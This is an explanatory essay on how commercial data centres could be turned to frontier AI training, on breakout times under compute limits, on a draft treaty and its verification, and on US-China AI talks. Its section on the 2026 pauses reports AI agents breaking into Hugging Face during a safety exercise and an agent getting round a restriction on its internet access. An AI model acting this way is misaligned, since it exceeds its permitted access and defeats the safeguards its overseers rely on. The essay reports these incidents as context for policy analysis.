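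Early funding also helped. The Naval Historical Center credits the work-relief programmes of the 1930s with repairing and modernising navy yards that would otherwise have been "critically unprepared". By December 1941 the Navy had more than $350 million available for yard improvements and had finished many of the projects. In 1917, by contrast, the United States declared war before it created the corporation to build its merchant ships.

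## How commercial data centres can be turned to frontier AI training

Civilian yards could supply the navies with hulls but hardly any turrets or high-power turbines. Commercial data centres come closer to having everything that frontier AI training needs. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable of its time. Its developer creates it in a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts its training data well. Running the finished model to serve users is called inference. Companies often buy the same chips for both jobs, so a data centre that answers chatbot questions one month could train a new model the next, if it has the right network, software and staff.

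### What a training run needs

Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single sum such as an addition or multiplication. The total is:

*FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of top speed achieved × running time*

According to a 2024 report by IFP, a Washington think tank, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was reportedly trained on 25,000 chips for 95 days. The run achieved 33 per cent of the chips' top speed and drew about 30 megawatts (MW). With the Nvidia chips of the time, that comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-3, three years earlier, took about a seventieth as much computation. Its cluster's top speed was only six times lower, but the run lasted just 15 days and achieved 20 per cent of that speed. A developer can therefore make up for a small cluster by running it longer, but IFP calculated that beyond about 14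 months it would do better to start later with improved chips and software.

The chips also need fast links, because they all work on the same model. In each step, every chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then combine their results before the next step begins, so one slow chip or bad cable holds up all the others. Inference needs far fewer links, since a single server or a small group can answer a request. A company that builds a site only for inference can save money by leaving out the network that joins thousands of servers.

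Storage has to supply the training data and save regular copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that a failure does not waste weeks of work. The data is large but easy to move, at least for text. IFP estimated that the largest language models in 2024 needed around ten trillion words. Power and cooling must support nearly all the chips at once for months.

Software divides the model among the chips and restarts the run after a fault. Engineers who have managed training runs before can tell whether a strange result comes from a broken chip, a programming error or a poor choice of settings. A company that has only rented out servers may have few such engineers.

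| What the run needs | Shipyard counterpart |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Heavy guns and mountings, which very few firms made |
| Fast links between chips | Reduction gears, which let turbines drive a propeller efficiently |
| Storage | The yard's stockyard and stores |
| Power and cooling | A berth long and strong enough for the hull |
| Data | Steel plate |
| Software | The ship's design and the templates made from it |
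| Experienced staff | Loftsmen and turret fitters |

The first pairing is the least exact because cloud customers rent the same advanced chips that frontier developers train on, whereas merchant shipowners did not buy battleship turrets.

### From serving customers to training

Some companies already switch chips between serving customers and training models every day. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, said in early 2025 that it used its servers for customers during the day and moved some of them to research and training at night, when demand fell. At its busiest, the service ran on about 2,200 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. DeepSeek also ran both kinds of work itself and had prepared the software beforehand.

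A larger and less familiar conversion would take longer. Companies publish little about how long each step takes, so the times below are rough estimates for a cluster of around 100,000 modern chips that already has a training network. Some steps can overlap.

| Step | Plausible time | Shipyard counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Move or drop customer work | Hours to days for the owner's own services, weeks or months if it honours rental contracts | Clearing merchant hulls from the slips |
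| Reallocate the chips | Hours to days | Assigning slips to naval orders |
| Check the network | Days to two weeks | Aligning engines and shafts |
| Load data and software | Hours to days, or months for an unfamiliar type of chip | Bringing in steel and drawings |
| Trial runs and early repairs | Days to several weeks | Sea trials |

Contracts probably matter more than engineering in the first step, freeing chips from their current users. Amazon's cloud service sells spare capacity at a discount and can reclaim it with two minutes' notice. Large AI customers usually reserve their chips for a year or more, and an owner that evicted them would lose revenue and face lawsuits. A company could instead free chips from its own services by limiting each user's usage or switching users to a smaller model. A government could override the contracts, as the Admiralty did when it requisitioned liners.

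Reallocating chips mostly means changing the software that assigns work to them. The difficulty is finding enough chips of one type that are close together on the network. If a cluster contains two generations of chip, the faster ones wait for the slower ones unless engineers divide the work unevenly.

The network check takes longer because serving customers may never have sent heavy traffic between all the chips at once, so weak cables can go unnoticed. Engineers test each server, then small groups, then the whole cluster. If a cluster has 200,000 links and one in a thousand is faulty, technicians who can fix 50 a day will need four days for the repairs. The best published guide to how slow such work can be is for new hardware. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, chips take weeks or months after delivery to become operational. An existing cluster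 should take less time, because its racks, power and cooling are already working.

Ten trillion words of text take up about 60 terabytes, which a line carrying 100 gigabits a second can deliver in 80 minutes. A video collection a thousand times larger would take 56 days on the same line, so a developer would need many lines or would have to store the data at the site in advance. Moving to a different make of chip takes longer than loading either. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium chips need different low-level software from Nvidia's, and a team may spend months making a large model run efficiently on unfamiliar hardware.

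Failures continue throughout the run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 Nvidia chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop every half hour. The run restarts from its last checkpoint, and engineers have a standard approximation for how often to save one:

*Best interval between checkpoints = √(2 × time to save one × average time between failures)*

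If failures come every 30 minutes and saving a checkpoint takes one minute, the best interval between checkpoints is about eight minutes. The cluster then spends roughly a quarter of its time saving checkpoints and repeating lost work. If saving takes ten seconds, the best interval falls to about three minutes and the lost time to about a tenth, which is why training clusters need fast storage. Meta still kept its run going for more than 90 per cent of the time, because its software restarted most jobs automatically. A company without that software could start a run within weeks but would waste much of its compute.

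### Capacity that converts and capacity that does not

Clusters that developers already use for research are the fastest to convert to frontier training, because the chips, network and staff are in place and the company only has to stop its experiments. These clusters resemble the big naval yards, which could start building another ship of a familiar type.

Large clusters of general AI chips that serve customers come next, and they are more like a yard such as Harland and Wolff's, which built both warships and liners. Colossus 1 in Tennessee shows that such a cluster can switch users. According to Epoch AI's June 2026 list of sites, it is owned by SpaceXAI, the AI company formerly known as xAI, but used by Anthropic, a rival developer. The list does not give how long the switch took or what share of the work is training.

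Chips built for inference are harder to use for training. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most frontier training runs probably use 8-bit floating-point numbers, while inference is more likely to use simpler formats such as 4-bit integers. A chip designed for the simpler formats may be bad at the tiny adjustments that training requires, and may also have too little memory or too few links to other chips. Amazon's Inferentia chips and several start-ups' designs are in this group. They are like the works that built reciprocating engines for cargo ships, whose engines suited corvettes but not cruisers.

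Inference chips could still contribute indirectly to training. Developers now do part of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training rewards the successful ones. Making the attempts is inference. In May 2025 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, released a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way, using computers around the world to make the attempts. A developer could use inference chips for this work and keep its general chips for updating the model.

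Ordinary cloud servers, which run websites and databases, contribute almost nothing to frontier AI training. A typical server processor performs a few trillion operations a second, against about 2,000 trillion for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022. Clancy and Naugle (2026) point out in *AI Sovereignty* that older data centres may also lack the electrical capacity and liquid cooling that current AI cabinets need, and may need major upgrades before they can house them.

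Epoch AI estimates that a new AI site costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, made up of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. Using an empty data centre of the right kind would therefore save less than a third of the cost, which is about the share of the Admiralty's 1939 spending that went on hulls. Old cloud buildings would save less, and the owner would still have to obtain the chips. Building from scratch takes even longer than conversion. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

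### Training across distant sites

Small sites could matter more if several could train one model together, but they would have to exchange results after each step. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and the sites need two bytes to describe the change to each one, so each exchange involves two terabytes. A line carrying 100 gigabits a second would take 160 seconds to send them, while the calculation might take ten seconds, so the chips would be idle for more than 90 per cent of the time.

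Large companies can partly solve this with faster links between sites. IFP reported that Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on 55,000 TPUs in more than one data centre, and that Google, Microsoft and Meta were investing heavily in links between campuses. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had connected its new Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fibre so that they could work as one system. Epoch AI's figures and projections for mid-2026 put the two sites' combined capacity at 1.2 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power), slightly more than the largest single site had.

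The alternative is for sites to communicate less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In tests on small models it matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In the trillion-parameter example, exchanging results every 500 steps would add 160 seconds to about 5,000 seconds of calculation, or about 3 per cent.

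Groups have since used such methods over the ordinary internet. A common rule of thumb is that a training run takes six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |

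Covenant-72B took somewhat more computation than GPT-3 did in 2020 and about a fortieth as much as GPT-4. These runs therefore don't show that scattered sites could train a frontier model, although the runs grew about eightfold in 16 months. Larger models are harder to train this way because each site has to hold and update a whole copy, which rules out the smallest sites. Letting the copies train for longer between synchronisations can also produce a worse model. The nearest shipyard counterpart is the British landing-craft programme, which spread the work among inland firms but worked best for simple vessels.

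### How much compute there is and who uses it

A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its rated top speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The unit does not account for memory or the links between chips, so it can overstate what an inference chip would add to a training run, much as gross tonnage overstated the naval value of merchant yards.

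Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. The total has grown a good deal since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

Five frontier developers used the following amounts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

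| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together they come to about 6.1 million, or nearly two-fifths of the chips that were running. Most of the world's AI compute was therefore doing other work, such as running advertising systems, search features and smaller companies' models. This work is the closest counterpart to the merchant shipbuilding that filled the yards between the wars.

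Frontier developers use only part of their own compute for training. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of released models, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. Half of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 would be about 870,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI calculates that one million could support dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. OpenAI could have greatly enlarged its biggest run by stopping experiments, without reducing service to customers. Comparable figures for other developers are scarcer.

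Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owned the most, with roughly a quarter of the total, or about 5 million H100-equivalents. Google DeepMind used less than a third of that amount. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all they use, so either would depend partly on the companies it rents from to enlarge its training.

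A data centre's location can be a poor guide to who controls or uses it. Customers abroad can rent many of the systems listed in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) through the cloud. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of these projects, which made up 48 per cent of total investment. The figures are rough because data collection ended in 2024 and more than a third of the investment had no identifiable operator.

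China's largest sites appear to be much smaller than America's. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Huawei's site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site in Tennessee. Colossus 2 had about 946 MW of power for its computing equipment in September 2026, the most of any site at the time. By November, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed it, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

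| Site | Power for computing, November 2026 | H100-equivalents | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 820,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,100,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,000,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |

*The H100-equivalents are projections that Epoch AI made in June 2026 for between June and November.*

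New Carlisle has the most power but the least computing capacity of the three, because Amazon's Trainium chips perform fewer calculations per watt. The record for power at a single site has doubled about every ten months, and the record for computing capacity about every seven. Microsoft's Wisconsin site should reach 2,263 MW in 2028 if construction keeps to plan.

### Measuring sites from satellites and permits

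Most of these figures come from outside observers, since owners seldom publish the size of a site. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and databases, then buys satellite images of them. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has rows of cooling units on or around the buildings, lines of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A series of images also shows when workers cleared the land and finished the roofs.

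The cooling equipment gives the first estimate of size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts count the units, measure their fans and use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat each can remove:

*Power for computing = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other heat*

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. A model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, and the water flow listed in a permit works out at almost exactly the same figure.

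Permits also provide details that an image can't show. Companies in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application may list the generators' number and power, the planned buildings and the owner's name. At Abilene, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, including cooling, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Analysts then convert power into chips. They divide it by the power of one chip and by 1.74, which allows for the rest of the server and other computing equipment. At Abilene, a recent Nvidia chip uses up to 1,200 watts and counts as about 2.5 H100s, so:

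*824,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 395,000 chips, or about 1 million H100-equivalents*

This matches the projection in the table, but the number of chips is less certain than the power. If nobody has disclosed the chip type, analysts infer it from what the owner was buying at the time.

About 80 per cent of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which puts Abilene between roughly 590 and 1,150 MW. Some errors are larger. Analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers, and their model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no visible fans outside. Sites below 100 MW are easy to miss, and Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 78 per cent.

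Between the wars, naval attachés could count building slips more easily than gun turrets. Satellite analysts can estimate the number of chips, the scarcer input, in a data centre, but their images do not show how the chips are networked or whether they are training a model or serving customers. Data centres also typically use only 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, so capacity is an imperfect guide to activity.

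Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud operators could probably tell large-scale training from inference and measure the compute each job uses, without reading a customer's code or data. Billing records and basic technical data on how the hardware runs would provide most of the evidence. They add that these methods still need to be made harder for customers to evade. An operator secretly training its own model would also have little reason to report it.

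## How long an AI breakout would take, and proposals to limit it

An operator that decided to exceed a limit on AI training would first have to free its chips, check the network and load the software. After that, the time would depend on the size of the run and the speed of the cluster:

*Breakout time = conversion delay + C ÷ (N × P × u)*

Here *C* is the run's total FLOP, *N* the number of chips, *P* the top speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and *u* the share of that speed the run achieves.

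A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (about that of an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic), would perform 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second if it achieved 35 per cent of its top speed. It would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which one proposed treaty would ban training, in about 8 hours. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the one behind xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, would take about 165 days. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's run as the largest known, though newer models may have used more.

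| Chips | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 days | 5.7 years | about 2,800 years |
| 10,000 | 48 minutes | 3.3 days | 4.5 years |
| 100,000 | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 165 days |
| 1,000,000 | 29 seconds | 48 minutes | 17 days |

*Computing time only, with P = 10¹⁵ and u = 0.35.*

The figures for a million chips are too optimistic, because larger clusters fail more often. At the failure rate Meta recorded when training Llama 3, a run on a million chips would be interrupted about every three minutes. Even if the cluster could save a checkpoint in ten seconds, it would lose about a third of its time, and the largest run in the table would take about 25 days.

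The conversion delay matters most for small runs. If the operator needed four weeks to prepare the 100,000-chip cluster, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take four weeks and 8 hours in total. The cluster could perform 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in four weeks, so any smaller run would take longer to prepare than to compute. Outsiders would have little chance of catching such a run in progress, so they would need to notice the preparations. A run the size of Grok 4's would give them more than five months to notice it.

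### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If a government kept to a limit for *t* years while its researchers went on working, its breakout time would become:

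*Breakout time = conversion delay + C ÷ (3ᵗ × N × P × u)*

The next table applies this to a model as capable as one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. The calculation uses the same 100,000 chips and a four-week conversion delay.

| Years since the limit began | Computing time | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 165 days | 193 days |
| 1 | 55 days | 83 days |
| 2 | 18 days | 46 days |
| 3 | 6 days | 34 days |

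After three years, the operator would spend most of its breakout time on preparation. Buying more chips would then help it much less than keeping its staff together and its training software tested.

Better algorithms also weaken the limit. At the same rate of improvement, a developer that never exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP could match today's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in less than six years. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

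### What total FLOP leaves out

Developers run many smaller experiments before the final training run. If the experiments needed as much computation as the final run, the 100,000-chip cluster would need 330 days for both, and longer if some experiments had to wait for the results of others. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, suggest that such preparation partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and effort than expected.

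An operator could avoid the largest training run by starting from an existing model. Post-training, the further training that follows the main run, can improve an older model with much less computation. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Newer reasoning models can also give better answers by computing for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. Scher and colleagues therefore want a limit in place before anyone trains a dangerous model. A government that already had one could break out by using it, and preventing this would require control over inference (running models) as well as training.

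A FLOP total also doesn't measure the quality of the training data or the experience of the engineers. Two countries with the same number of chips could therefore have very different breakout times.

### Pooling commercial clusters

A government could shorten the computing time by combining several companies' chips. The five frontier developers listed in the previous section used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a government ran all of them on one model for 100 days, at the speeds assumed above, it could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 37 times the Grok 4 run. The chips of OpenAI, the largest developer, could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time, so pooling would provide about 3.5 times as much computation.

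Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how much computing an American national project could do by the end of 2027. They assumed three years of spending at the peak rate of the Apollo moon programme, about 0.8 per cent of US GDP, or $244 billion a year at 2025 prices. They allowed a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware, and assumed that chips would offer 30 per cent more speed per dollar each year. Running the chips for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed would give about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

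Berg and Ho also extrapolated Nvidia's sales in the United States, which gave 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run and roughly two years ahead of the trend. The two methods agree partly because American companies were already on course to spend that much on chips, so a national project would largely mean putting those purchases under one organisation. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone, without faster construction, would give the largest project four or five times as much compute, or about a year's normal growth.

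Power might have delayed the project, since the 27 million chips would need about 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could find enough. Companies already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could direct that power to the project under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. Even so, 7.4 GW at one site would be about seven times what the largest site had for computing in November 2026. If the power for computing at the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach only about 2.5 GW by the end of 2027.

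Several sites could share the run if the links between them were good enough. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an earlier forecast, estimated that a network of American data centres could support runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The range is wide because the power available to such a network might be anywhere from 2 to 45 GW.

Berg and Ho don't predict that any government will try this. They point out that a national project might follow a war over Taiwan, which would interrupt the supply of chips just as the government wanted more. A government would also probably not commit every chip to a single run at first, because a mistake could waste months of work. The pooled figures are therefore upper estimates of what a government could do quickly.

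### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their AI training in 2026. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI then paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its 18 August announcement. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

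OpenAI kept its chips, staff and training software during its pause, so *N*, *P* and *u* in the formula did not change and the conversion delay was close to zero. Developing better algorithms during a pause would shorten the time to the next model. The pause could still serve its purpose, because OpenAI had stopped to improve its security and could do that without giving up any hardware.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got round a restriction on its internet access. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had further safeguards. OpenAI set that condition itself and would decide whether it had met it. A rival government would want more assurance than that before it stopped its own training, so proposals for an international limit focus mostly on chips and inspection.

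### A draft treaty that counts chips

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead a coalition that any country could join. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Post-training of a model that predated the treaty could use no more than 10²³ FLOP.

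| Training run | Approximate FLOP | Under the draft's size limits |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 5 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | Illegal |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | Illegal |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Illegal |

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B might still not get approval, because the draft restricts research into training across scattered sites. Such training could let someone build a powerful model outside the monitored data centres.

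Scher and colleagues deliberately set the upper limit on training computation below the amount used for leading models in 2025, to allow for better algorithms. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit computation instead.

The draft also covers latent capacity, which the naval treaties mostly did not. Within 120 days, each government would have to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) at a site it had declared to the coalition. It would register the type, number and location of the chips and how they were linked, and update the register at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned.

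Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, if they used 8-bit arithmetic and ran at half their top speed. The owner of a small cluster could therefore do modest training without permission but could not practically reach the illegal range. A lower limit on cluster size would cover more clusters but be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100.

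The treaty would also cover new chips. Inspectors would follow them from the factory to a declared site, which is feasible because a few companies dominate key steps in production. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. China's growing domestic chip industry makes tracking harder.

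To limit breakout, the coalition's governing council could cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing for replacement and modest growth. A country would need the council's unanimous approval to import chip-making equipment. Chips last only a few years, but a country that built factories under the treaty and then withdrew could keep making chips for much longer.

### Checking what the chips are doing

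Inspectors who knew where the chips were would still have to find out whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator declares every job its chips have run, and inspectors check enough of those declarations to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow an illegal training run.

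The inspectors would have to account for nearly all the computing time at a large site. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 3.6 million would allow 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the speeds assumed earlier, more than four times the draft's upper limit. At 99 per cent, the remainder would allow about 9 × 10²³ FLOP in a month, just under the limit, but 1.1 × 10²⁵ over a year.

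Inspectors could check a declaration by rerunning part of the job and comparing the results. They would need the operator's code and data, so the rerun would have to take place in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak them, and no such data centre exists yet.

Another approach is to make the chips bad at training. In one version, inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones outside. If each group had an outside line of one gigabit a second and served customers 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes a token, this traffic would use about 0.3 per cent of the line. Training a trillion-parameter model would require sending two terabytes after every step, which would take more than four hours on the same line. Training methods that exchange results less often would be slowed less, so inspectors might have to lower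 the speed of the outside lines over time.

Inspectors could install such limits with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code. The limits would also lengthen the conversion delay, because the operator would have to replace the cabling before starting a run, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing the replacement.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, describes six methods, any of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. It considers how to combine several of them so that a government would have to defeat them all to cheat.

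| Method | Evidence it would provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | A log of what each chip has done | One side may not trust the other's chip suppliers |
| Devices on the network | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared jobs account for the energy used | Needs a trusted place to analyse the results |
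| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many staff know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spying, satellites and intercepted messages | Others can't easily check the findings |

The methods that rely on people could start soon, since governments have used versions of them for decades. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get round the technical methods until researchers make a lot more progress. Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion and thought most methods needed years of development, though inspectors with physical access could often make up for missing technology. They estimate, however, that in less than two years engineers could design and test one type of secure device that sits beside a chip and monitors it, and then fit it to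 existing chips.

### The main objections

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop every frontier developer from training a new general model of the kind it sells. Scher and colleagues accept that this would hurt industry and financial markets, and that the United States would give up its lead. They answer that companies could keep running existing models, that the treaty could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the loss. The last point persuades only people who think the chance is anywhere near that high. Those who think it much lower would probably give more weight to the lost medical and scientific progress.

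Secrecy is an obstacle to inspection for both companies and governments. Inspectors would see the training code and data of commercial rivals, and some sites might do military or intelligence work. The draft would have inspectors examine the data under supervision and take no copies, and it would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. Baker and colleagues propose devices that analyse activity without revealing the content, but nobody has tested these devices against a determined state. Baker and colleagues also warn that governments could misuse the inspection system to gather information and power, so they want several parties to approve any enforcement.

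As companies spend more, a fixed threshold meant for a few exceptional models would also apply to many others. In early 2025 only one model in Epoch AI's dataset, xAI's Grok 3, had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Meanwhile, better algorithms would make the models below the threshold more capable.

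In response, the draft would let its technical body change the thresholds at once for up to 30 days, after which the council would have to agree. It would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, which is probably the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview and monitor. But they admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

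The draft treaty leaves the chips in place, so a country that broke it could still move quickly. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the benefits of running existing models were worth the shorter breakout time, provided that others could detect and respond to a violation.

The response might be too slow. A government suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then ordered a special inspection, the government would have another 24 hours to admit the inspectors. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 chips could finish several training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, though it would barely have begun one the size of Grok 4's. The council would act only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States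 and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

The draft therefore lets any member act without waiting for the council, which would review the action afterwards. The member could impose sanctions first, then sabotage or seize the chips, and as a last resort attack the data centre. The threat of these measures might deter a small country, but attacking an American or Chinese data centre would mean attacking a nuclear power. For the two countries that matter most, the treaty would depend largely on inspectors already at the site and on each government's belief that cheating would endanger itself too.

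### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI at three summits in 2026, but none of the agreements they announced limits compute. In May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and planned further talks for November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

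The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the dialogue in a speech, which the Russian state agency Sputnik reported on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. Testing methods could eventually support a treaty, because inspectors would need an agreed way of judging models. But exchanging methods doesn't give either country the right to inspect the other's data centres.

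Specialists who spoke to VOA expected the two governments to agree on little more than notifying each other of incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. In his view, China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has reason to reject a limit that would preserve the American lead.

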